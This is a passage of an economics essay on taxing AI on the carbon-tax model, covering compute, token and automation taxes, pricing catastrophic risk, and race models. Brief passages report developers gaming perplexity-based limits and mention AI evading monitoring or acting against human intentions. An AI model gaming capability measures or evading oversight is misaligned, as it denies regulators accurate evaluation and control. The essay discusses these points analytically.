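# Taxing AI on the model of the carbon tax

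## What a carbon tax does, and the AI taxes proposed on its pattern

A carbon tax charges firms and households for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. It makes emitters pay for the damage they cause to other people, and economists widely regard it as one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. In 2026 American legislators and economists proposed several taxes on artificial intelligence (AI). Some rest on the same reasoning, that AI firms should pay for the harm they cause to people who had no say in what the firms built. Others have little in common with the carbon tax. They would raise money from a rich industry, which may well be worth doing, but for different reasons.

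### Pigou's rule

The reasoning behind a carbon tax comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as one of his examples. The factory owner pays for coal but not for the neighbours' dirty air, and so burns too much coal. The dirty air is an externality, a cost or benefit that an activity places on people who take no part in the decision. A Pigouvian tax is charged on each unit of the activity and equals its marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does to others.

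The tax should equal the marginal damage from emissions. Suppose that a firm can cut its emissions by a tonnes at a cost of C(a), and pays a tax t on every tonne it still emits. It minimizes its total cost by cutting until avoiding the next tonne costs as much as paying the tax on it, that is, until C′(a) = t. Society does best when each firm cuts until C′(a) = D′, where D′ is the damage from one more tonne. The firm therefore makes the cut that is best for society when t = D′. If the damage per tonne changes with total emissions, D′ must be the damage at the best level of emissions, not at today's level.

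An example with two factories illustrates what a single price achieves. Each factory emits 100 tonnes a year, and each tonne does $40 of harm. Cutting one more tonne costs factory A $1 for every tonne it has already cut. It costs factory B, which has older equipment, $4 for every tonne already cut. Under a tax of $40 a tonne, A cuts 40 tonnes and B cuts 10, because at that point cutting another tonne would cost either factory $40, the same as the tax. These cuts cost A $800 and B $200, and they prevent $2,000 of harm.

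Suppose instead that the government orders each factory to cut 25 tonnes. The air is just as clean, but the cuts cost about $1,560 instead of $1,000, because B's last tonne costs $100 while A could have cut another for $25. A single price avoids this extra cost. To set it, the government needs to know the harm that the emissions cause, but not either factory's costs. The tax also raises $6,000 on the 150 tonnes that remain, but this money is a by-product, because the factories would make the same cuts if the government handed it back to the public in equal shares.

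Cap-and-trade fixes the total quantity allowed and lets firms trade permits, so the market sets the price. With permits for 150 tonnes, A and B would trade until a permit cost $40, and would make the same cuts.

Governments use such taxes less than the theory would suggest. The law professors Masur and Posner call this a "massive failure of regulatory efficiency" and attribute it partly to political and symbolic reasons. But how well the theory applies also depends on the kind of harm being taxed, and carbon dioxide is close to ideal.

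### Why carbon suits a tax

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it, and one tax rate is right for everyone. There are also many emitters, and their costs of cutting emissions differ widely. The saving in the factory example came entirely from such differences. Emissions are easy to measure because burning a given amount of coal, oil or gas releases a known amount of carbon, so a tax office can infer them from fuel sales without metering every chimney. Each tonne also adds only a little harm to a very large total, so setting the rate somewhat too low leads to somewhat too much warming, and the government can correct the rate later.

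Many externalities lack these features. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), the most systematic attempt so far to match AI taxes to AI harms, gives the example of water for cooling data centres. Using a gallon does more harm where water is scarce, so a uniform tax per gallon would be too low there and too high where water is plentiful.

AI also has no unit as well defined as a tonne. A tax needs a base, the quantity on which the government charges it. The candidates for AI include compute (the computation used to train or run models) and tokens (the small units of text or data that a model processes). An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could define a single token in a digital world where things can be multiplied and rearranged without end. A company can change overnight how it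 counts tokens, but it cannot change how much carbon a tonne of coal contains.

### The proposals, by the harm they price

Faivre and Cen say an AI tax could correct a harmful activity by pricing it, redistribute AI's costs and gains, or fund oversight of the industry. A corrective tax needs a base close to the harm and a rate close to the marginal external cost. A tax for redistribution or oversight needs neither, and can be levied wherever there is revenue to raise. They also warn that AI's harms vary too much for any single tax to suit them all.

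**Electricity and emissions.** The carbon tax applies almost directly to AI's emissions. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI, arguing that emissions are among its most easily measured harms. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) borrows instead from emissions trading, so that academics and smaller companies could profit from running AI efficiently. Both address a real externality, but they apply only to AI. If a tonne of emissions does the same harm whoever emits it, a tonne from a data centre should cost the same as one from a cement works. A tax on data centres alone recreates the gap between factories A and B that a single price is meant to close. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* treats data centres' emissions as a serious issue but not a particularly large source. An economy-wide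 carbon tax would already cover them, and Faivre and Cen caution against charging twice for the same damage.

Faivre and Cen count higher local electricity bills as an externality. They report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, and that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Counting higher bills as an externality is partly doubtful, because economists usually exclude harm that comes only through a higher market price, where the seller gains what the buyer loses. The case is stronger for grid upgrades that utilities build for data centres and then charge to everyone, though a tax is not the only remedy. Ohio makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or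 not.

**Displaced workers.** A compute tax is a tax on the computation or computing hardware used for AI. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever" to slow automation, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes AI taxes. The tax is only loosely tied to job losses, because the same computation may replace a clerk or help one. Faivre and Cen concede that replacing workers "is not itself an externality". They locate the externality in wider effects, such as lost payroll tax and weaker demand for the skills of people who still have jobs. Economists have also modelled a direct automation tax, charged on each task or job moved from a person to a machine.

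**Catastrophic risk.** A developer that trains a more dangerous model keeps the profit, while the whole world bears the risk of a disaster such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. This fits the definition of an externality better than almost anything else on the list, but it has the fewest concrete tax designs. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing excess profits to address the risks of large models, but concede that such taxes "do not price particular externalities at the margin". They would take a great deal from a firm with a safe, lucrative product and nothing from a firm losing money on a dangerous one. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A better tax base would still leave open the question of what the risk costs per unit.

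A price may be the wrong tool for some harms. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar whom Transformer interviewed for *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, would impose tax penalties when an AI system defames someone or discriminates by race. Faivre and Cen object that putting a price on discrimination implies that some of it is acceptable as long as the firm pays.

Pigou's rule supports a subsidy rather than a tax if AI's use benefits outsiders more than it harms them. The economist Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, states the rule in its usual form and then asks whether governments should subsidise compute instead. This is a fair challenge to a tax on all AI use. It has much less force against a tax on one identified harm, such as emissions, because a government can subsidise the benefit and still charge for the damage.

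Some proposed AI taxes would only raise money. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would levy a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake in them through shares. Its findings describe AI as a public resource whose wealth the public should share. This is an argument about ownership, and a one-time tax on existing companies would not put a price on each additional unit of harm they cause. *Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers taxes on tokens, robots and computing power as possible sources of public revenue in an automated economy. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, which Roll Call described in *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), would draw on technology companies' profits to deal with job losses. The size of an externality would not determine whether any of these proposals is good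 policy.

### The token-tax bill and the surveys of late 2026

The most detailed bill before Congress mixes the purposes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It includes a token tax, which is a tax on the units of text or data that a model processes or produces for customers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a major AI company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and increase as it rises above that. PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* identifies the measure used as the U-4 rate, which adds to the ordinary unemployment count people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them.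 All the receipts would go to a new Work Protection Administration, for grants to create jobs in fields such as house-building, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

Casar said in a New York Times interview, excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that the tax has two measures because a company could otherwise escape it by redefining the token. At the starting rates, the backstop of 3% of revenue is the main tax, because it always exceeds 2% of token value for a company that sells its tokens at market value. The token measure gives the larger tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be if the company gave much of its service away.

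Casar intends the tax to be corrective, at least in part. He wrote in The American Prospect that it should "slow down job loss" as well as pay for jobs, and his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents it as a way to help cancel the tax break that companies get when they automate a job away. But it is a weak corrective by Pigou's rule. A company that spends $1 million on AI to dismiss its clerks faces the same charge as one that spends $1 million to give its clerks a better search tool. Each bears up to $30,000 of the tax, if the supplier passes it on in full.

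Tying the rate to unemployment has some merit, since a dismissed worker fares worse when jobs are scarce. But unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI. The provision for open-weight models, whose inner parameters anyone can download, comes closer to a Pigouvian tax. The company that deploys the model pays, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, so the liability depends on the harm. Casar answers economists who would prefer a higher corporate tax by arguing that sales of AI would grow as unemployment grew, so the money would arrive when people needed it. On the whole, the bill is a revenue measure with a mild corrective effect.

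Senator Ron Wyden's October draft is further from Pigou's model. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), he proposed an excise tax on data centre operators to fund help for displaced workers. A data centre's strain on the local grid is a poor guide to how many jobs its customers cut, so the tax is not matched to the harm it pays for.

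Few of the 34 taxes on Ramzanali's list, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in the same month, are corrective. He groups the taxes by what they fall on and who pays. The last column below shows the results of Pigou's test.

| Group | Taxes | Who pays | Corrective in Pigou's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Emissions tax: yes. Electricity tax and water fee: only if the rate follows local harm. Property, sales and receipts taxes: no |
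| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | No, unless harm rises steadily with each chip |
| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Surveillance data tax: possibly, though privacy is hard to price |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Mostly no. Token tax: a loose proxy at best |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Layoff tax and displaced worker surcharge: the closest, since they fall on the employer who cuts jobs |
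| General reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | No |

Ramzanali recommends none of the 34 over the others, and he says openly that he wants taxes to check corporate power as well as to price harm. Elena Patel, who wrote Brookings' October review, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), with Aparna Mathur, is more sceptical of combining goals in this way. In August she and Tracy Gordon argued in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions", because a tax that sharply cuts AI use destroys its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. This is true of a tax meant to achieve both goals in full, but it is not an objection to a Pigouvian tax, which is meant to bring about the right amount of the activity, whatever revenue results. For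 example, the $40 tax on the two factories cut their emissions by a quarter and still raised six times what the cuts cost.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. AI taxes had already drawn some interest across party lines. In June, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), the Republican senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", while his colleague Mike Rounds feared that a tax would send development to China. But the plans that Reuters collected after the election, in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), concern electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and legal liability, and do not include an AI tax. The closest idea is in Edwards (2026), *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, where Lauren Bridges of the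 University of Virginia names direct taxes on data centres, or smaller tax breaks for them, as ways Democrats might protect electricity customers. Casar's bill will lapse with the present Congress in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax can pass the Senate by simple majority under the budget rules, an advantage over most other AI legislation, but overriding a presidential veto would still take two-thirds of both houses.

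## Putting a price on the risk from AI

Setting the rate of a tax on catastrophic risk requires putting a money value on a small chance of many deaths. Governments already do this for other dangers. American safety regulators value a life at about $10 million, and the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies the same figure to AI in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person in the United States. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

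### From the value of a life to a tax rate

Jones uses this figure to work out how much society should spend on making AI safer. In his model, people give up some consumption now to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, and they should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra safety. His main case assumes a 1% risk and that spending could remove at most half of it. The best spending level is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones calculates these figures without placing any value on future generations.

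A Pigouvian tax rate depends on the risk added by one more unit of the activity, and none of these numbers measures that. The $100,000 is the value of removing a 1% risk entirely. The total risk from AI might be high even if one more training run adds almost nothing to it, for instance because several rivals are about to train an equivalent model anyway. Jones's model includes the fall in risk from another dollar spent on safety, but not the rise in risk from another training run.

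Suppose a developer trains a model using 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations engineers count to measure compute. Suppose this training run adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for each of the 340 million people in the United States. The expected toll is 3,400 deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $34 billion, an average of $34 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP.

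The arithmetic is simple, but the 1 in 100,000 is a guess, and the tax moves in proportion to it.

| Assumed added risk of death | Expected loss from the run | Tax per 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $340,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $34 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | $3.4 billion |

A large developer could probably absorb the lowest of these taxes, while the highest would end runs of this size. The example leaves out everyone outside the United States, and it gives an average cost per FLOP, not a marginal one. If the model only becomes dangerous near the end of its training, the last part of the computation adds nearly all of the risk.

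Carbon taxes rest on disputed numbers too. The usual guide to the tax rate is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate is $190 for a tonne released in 2020, more than three times the federal government's earlier $51, according to slides that EPA (2024) prepared for Vermont's climate council. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* gives $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. The first Trump administration used values of $1 to $8, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group.

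A wide range of estimates cannot by itself rule out an AI tax, since estimates of the social cost of carbon range from $1 to $340. But most of the disagreement over carbon comes from choices about how heavily to discount the future and whether to count damage abroad. Researchers who make similar choices get similar answers. RFF's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* reports a central figure of $185, close to the EPA's, although the EPA drew partly on the same research.

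With AI, the dispute is over how much a given run changes the chance of disaster. The best evidence is expert opinion about the total risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Such an estimate can't be converted into a harm per FLOP, whatever the discount rate.

### Compute and capability as tax bases

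Catastrophic risk from AI probably does not grow in step with compute the way harm from carbon grows with tonnes emitted, so a fixed rate per FLOP would also track it poorly. The first model to reach a new level of ability may add a lot of risk, because it makes something dangerous possible and spurs rivals to catch up. The tenth model at that level adds much less, yet a flat tax would charge its developer just as much for the same compute. A government could instead exempt runs well below the current frontier and tax larger runs only on their compute above the threshold. This would follow the harm more closely, though the rate would still be a guess.

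The main defence of taxing compute is that officials can at least measure it. Training a large model uses many chips in a data centre, and the operator records their use to bill customers. Officials could count chip-hours without judging what the finished model can do. This is an advantage over taxing tokens, which a company can redefine.

Compute is nevertheless a poor guide to a model's ability. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. At the middle rate in the table, such a model would owe less than $3.4 billion. A wasteful developer that needed 10²⁷ FLOP to build an equally capable model would owe $34 billion.

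A steelmaker that learns to make the same steel with less coal rightly pays less carbon tax, because it does less harm. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less compute would also pay less compute tax, but its model would be just as dangerous. A compute tax would therefore encourage research into more efficient training, which makes powerful models cheaper for everyone.

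Taxing ability itself would avoid this problem if someone could measure ability reliably. In late 2026 the leading laboratories were arguing about how to do so, though to set voluntary limits on development rather than a tax. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and so falls as the model improves. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is useful for research but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

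The main drawback is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for doing tasks well. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that did about equally well in pretraining but have overall capability scores of 127 and 149. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), using Kaplan's figures, reports that GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scores only 137. A tax on low perplexity would therefore charge more for GPT-4.5 than for the more capable o3.

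Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their perplexity look worse, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of AI acting against human intentions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such gaming, in which a very capable model has infinite perplexity because it never produces the letter Z. The paper still supports a limit, because auditors would probably notice anything so crude and the rules could improve over time. A tax would make the auditors' job harder, because every small worsening of the score would save the developer money.

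Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger than compute or perplexity. But they are the kind of evidence a regulator uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it is hard to see how anyone would convert them into dollars per unit.

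### Charging before or after the harm

A regulator that cannot estimate the harm in advance could wait and charge for the damage after it occurs. This ex-post tax works much like legal liability, where a court makes a company pay for what it has done. An ex-ante tax charges for the expected harm beforehand. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) contains the most careful comparison of the two for AI.

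The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release a product to everyone or test it on a limited group. A trial may reveal how much harm the product does to people who have no say in its use, and a larger trial is more likely to do so. In the second period, the developer decides whether to release or withdraw the product. Without regulation, the developer releases products too readily because it considers only the harm it suffers itself as one member of the population.

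An ex-post tax equal to everyone else's losses solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risks. The developer then expects to pay for all the harm that society expects, so its most profitable choice is also the best one for society. This applies to the size of the trial as well as the final release.

The tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose a product would earn $100 million, and society sees a 10% chance that it will do $1.5 billion of damage, an expected loss of $150 million. The developer puts the chance at 2%, so it expects a tax bill of only $30 million and goes ahead. A developer that was certain its product was harmless would ignore the tax, whatever the rate.

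An ex-ante tax does better here. If the regulator charges $150 million in advance, based on its own estimate, the developer has nothing to gain from release, whatever it believes. But an optimistic developer expects good results from the trial, so it overvalues the trial and runs it on too many people. To correct this, the tax on the trial must rise with the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. Asking the developer would not help, because it could pay less by claiming to be pessimistic.

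Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can reach the best outcome by requiring a trial, limiting how many people take part, and then using the results to decide whether to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and will run the largest one allowed.

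Even when the developer's beliefs are private, a tax can secure the right decision in the second period by charging nothing on a beneficial product and taking all the revenue from a harmful one. The tax gets only the size of the trial wrong, because a single rate has to suit developers with different beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that a discontinuous tax could reproduce the required trial by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the right choice. Such a tax amounts to a rule with a very large fine, and has little in common with a carbon tax's steady charge per tonne.

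The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that a product does no further damage once the developer withdraws it. These assumptions are reasonable for software that spreads false information, but much less so for an AI model that could help a single user design a pathogen, or one whose parameters anyone can download and keep. Such AI models would have to be tested in closed conditions before anyone outside had access. Approval still requires the regulator to make its own estimate of the expected harm, but the regulator only needs to know whether the harm exceeds the benefit, which is easier than finding the exact rate for a tax.

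Bankruptcy weakens ex-post charges further. In the example above, a developer with $100 million of revenue and nothing else could pay only a fifteenth of the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues find that an ex-post tax capped at the developer's sales revenue fails even if the developer and society agree about the risks, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay. Required testing and approval still produce the best outcome.

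### What a higher price does to a race

Guerreiro and colleagues consider a single developer, but the companies at the frontier are racing one another. A compute tax could slow the race without making it safer, because it also raises the cost of the compute that developers need for safety research.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Performance grows with the compute allocated to it, raised to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows with the compute allocated to it, raised to the power α. It falls with performance, raised to the power θ, because more capable systems are harder to make safe.

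Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2 to the power α − θβ. If θ is greater than α/β, this exponent is negative, so more compute of both kinds makes a disaster more likely and a higher price makes it less likely. If θ is less than α/β, a higher price makes a disaster more likely. For example, suppose α and β both equal one half. Halving all compute then raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 41% if θ is 2, but lowers them by about 16% if θ is one half.

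Real developers would also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically to allow for this. With identical competitors, a higher price still improved safety only if performance scaled faster with spending than safety did, at every set of values they tried. They have not proved that this holds in general. No one knows whether performance does scale faster than safety in AI, because there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

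Competitors can differ, and a tax in one country would make them differ more. In the model, giving one developer modestly cheaper compute can reduce safety, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it rewards safety directly.

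Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why the danger itself does not slow the race. In a simple example, two rivals can each deploy a system with a 90% chance of being safe. Deployment costs $100 billion, being first is worth $300 billion, and a disaster would cost each side $5 trillion. These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is Tan's. A side that deploys first has an expected gain of $270 billion from the prize, but it also spends $100 billion on deployment and has an expected loss of $500 billion from disaster, which leaves it $330 billion worse off. A side that waits while its rival deploys has the same expected loss from disaster and no chance at the prize, so it expects to lose $500 billion. Each side would therefore rather go first, even though both expect to end up worse off than if neither had deployed.

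If the disaster were ten times worse, both sides' expected losses would rise by the same $4.5 trillion, and going first would still be better by $170 billion. The shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, so it deters neither side. A worse disaster even strengthens one side's reason to go first if that side believes its own system is safer than its rival's.

This result depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the side that held back would face less risk, and the possibility of catastrophe would again affect its decision. Tan contrasts the result with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the sides choose before the race begins. His model describes a race already under way, so it is persuasive only to the extent that the real race has begun.

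A charge that falls only on the side that deploys does not cancel out. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if that side would be privately liable for more than $1.7 trillion after a disaster. Tan calculates that the liability must be twice the disaster's cost to each side, or $10 trillion here, for developers to deploy only when the combined benefit to both sides outweighs the risk. He concedes that no company or government could put up such a sum, but a smaller liability would still deter some deployments. The cost is doubled because the model has two players. If they are companies rather than countries, the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else.

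An ordinary charge imposed after the harm could also fail because, after a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to pay or collect it. Tan would therefore make the developer hand over the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not any harm followed. His equations use a simpler rule, under which the developer loses the money only if the system turns out to be unsafe. The version he recommends is a deposit used to enforce a licensing rule. Like the required trials of Guerreiro and colleagues, it would work only if someone could test a model well enough to certify it.

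## Taxing automation, and whether the revenue brings a second benefit

Lost wages are much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but, as Faivre and Cen concede, replacing workers is not in itself an externality. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $20,000. In a labour market that works well, another employer would pay the clerk about the same wage, so the clerk soon produces $50,000 of something else, and society gains the same $30,000 that the firm saves. If many firms automate at once, wages may fall, but economists call that loss pecuniary because, like a rise in electricity prices, it comes only through the market.

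A corrective tax on automation is therefore justified only if some further market failure makes the firm's saving larger than society's. If the clerk cannot find another job, for example, the firm still saves $30,000, while society pays $20,000 for work that an idle person could have done. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) mention several failures that other economists have studied, such as displaced workers being unable to borrow while they look for new work. They propose a different one, which is that firms that automate reduce one another's sales.

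### A tax on each automated task

In the model, N identical firms sell in one industry, and each chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into the next task rises. A displaced worker spends less on the industry's products. This lost spending, ℓ, equals the wage, times the share of the wage that the worker does not recover from a new job or benefits, times the share of income that workers spend in the industry.

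The firms split the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N, its share of the lost spending ℓ. It stops when the cost of fitting AI into the next task reaches s − ℓ/N, after automating a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding joint decision, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose, so it stops at the joint optimum.

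Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does a task for 0.3, so s is 0.7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their pay and workers spend half their income in the industry, ℓ is 0.35. With ten firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would earn more if they all stopped at 35%. A tax of 0.315 per automated task would lower automation to that level.

Both firms and workers lose from the extra automation. At 35%, automation adds 0.061 to a firm's profit, averaged over all its tasks. At 66.5% it adds only 0.012, because falling sales cancel most of the saving. Workers keep about 76% of their original income in the first case and 53% in the second. No firm gains by holding back alone, since its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whatever it does. A universal basic income would not change the firms' choice, because it adds the same amount to sales however much they automate.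 A tax on profits takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same.

The automation tax would raise 0.110 per task, more than the 0.061 that automation adds to profit, so firms would probably oppose it unless the government gave the money back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on displaced workers. If retraining raised the share of pay these workers recover from 30% to 60%, ℓ would fall to 0.2 and the tax to 0.18. If they recovered all of their pay, no tax would be necessary. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, which would justify a subsidy. Past layoffs have usually left workers with large and lasting losses, so ℓ seems more likely to be positive.

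The model's treatment of a single industry as a closed system is harder to defend. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half there, the gap between the firms' choice and the joint optimum would shrink only from 31.5 to 28.6 percentage points, because the model still counts the other half as lost, even though other industries would receive it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since laid-off workers spend less everywhere. That is true only if total spending falls, which requires that owners save more than businesses invest and that the central bank does not make up the difference.

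Their measure of the harm is also doubtful. In the basic model, each firm produces the same quantity whoever does the work, so the fall in spending only lowers the price. Other customers then buy the goods that displaced workers can no longer afford, and pay less for them. The calculation leaves out those customers' gain, a problem the paper acknowledges only in an extension where AI also raises output. Much of the supposed externality may therefore be pecuniary after all.

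### Robot taxes and inequality

Earlier arguments for taxing robots mostly rest on inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) divides workers into those in routine jobs, which robots can do, and those in non-routine jobs, which robots make more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what work they can do. If it is generous to low earners, non-routine workers can cut their hours and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes this less tempting and allows more generous support, but it also makes production less efficient.

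The case for the tax weakens as the workforce changes. Workers already in routine jobs cannot switch in this model, but young people choose their skills, and generous support for routine work would discourage them from learning other skills. The discussion paper behind the article, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), puts the best tax rate at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. The rate falls to zero once the original routine workers have retired. A government would have to commit to this schedule, because in every later decade it would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then in routine work.

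Rebelo and colleagues also disagree with Bill Gates, who argued that robots should be taxed to replace the revenue lost from the jobs they eliminate. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no loss to replace.

The economists Costinot and Werning also find that inequality justifies a similarly small tax, which MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax in the ten-firm example is far larger. At 0.315 per task, it would more than double the AI's cost of 0.3. The example's figures are illustrative, but justifying a tax on that scale would require much better evidence that lost demand is a real externality.

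Inequality might also justify a tax that steers research towards tools that help workers rather than replace them. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) summarizes work by Korinek and Stiglitz, who call the harm to wages a "social pecuniary externality" when redistribution is costly. The argument weakens once labour is worth so little that no such tool could restore its value.

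### The double dividend

A government could use the revenue from an AI tax to cut payroll or income taxes, which discourage work. Environmental economists call the hoped-for result a double dividend, meaning that a corrective tax reduces a harm and also pays for cuts in taxes that damage the economy. Under the weak form of the claim, a corrective tax costs the economy less if the revenue funds these cuts than if the government returns it in equal payments. Under the strong form, the swap costs the economy nothing, or even brings a gain, without counting the reduction in harm. If the strong form were true, supporters of AI taxes would need to show only that the harm exists, not how large it is.

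The weak form has good support. Goulder (2000), in *Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, reports that American cuts in sulphur dioxide under the 1990 Clean Air Act could have cost about 25% less if the government had auctioned the permits and used the money to reduce other taxes, instead of giving the permits away.

The strong form usually fails, because a corrective tax is partly a tax on work. Suppose a worker earns $100, pays $40 in income tax and spends $10 of the remaining $60 on a polluting good. A 20% tax on that good would raise $2 if she bought as much as before, enough to cut her income tax by $2 and leave her where she started. But the tax is meant to make her buy less. If she buys only $8 worth, it raises $1.60, and her income tax can fall by only that much.

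For each $100 she earns, the higher price takes about $1.80 off what her pay is worth to her, which discourages work. Goulder calls this the tax-interaction effect. The income tax cut gives back $1.60 and encourages work, which he calls the revenue-recycling effect. That leaves her about 20 cents worse off. She also gets cleaner air, but she would get that whether or not she worked, so it gives her no reason to work more. If she works less, the government loses its 40% share of the earnings she gives up.

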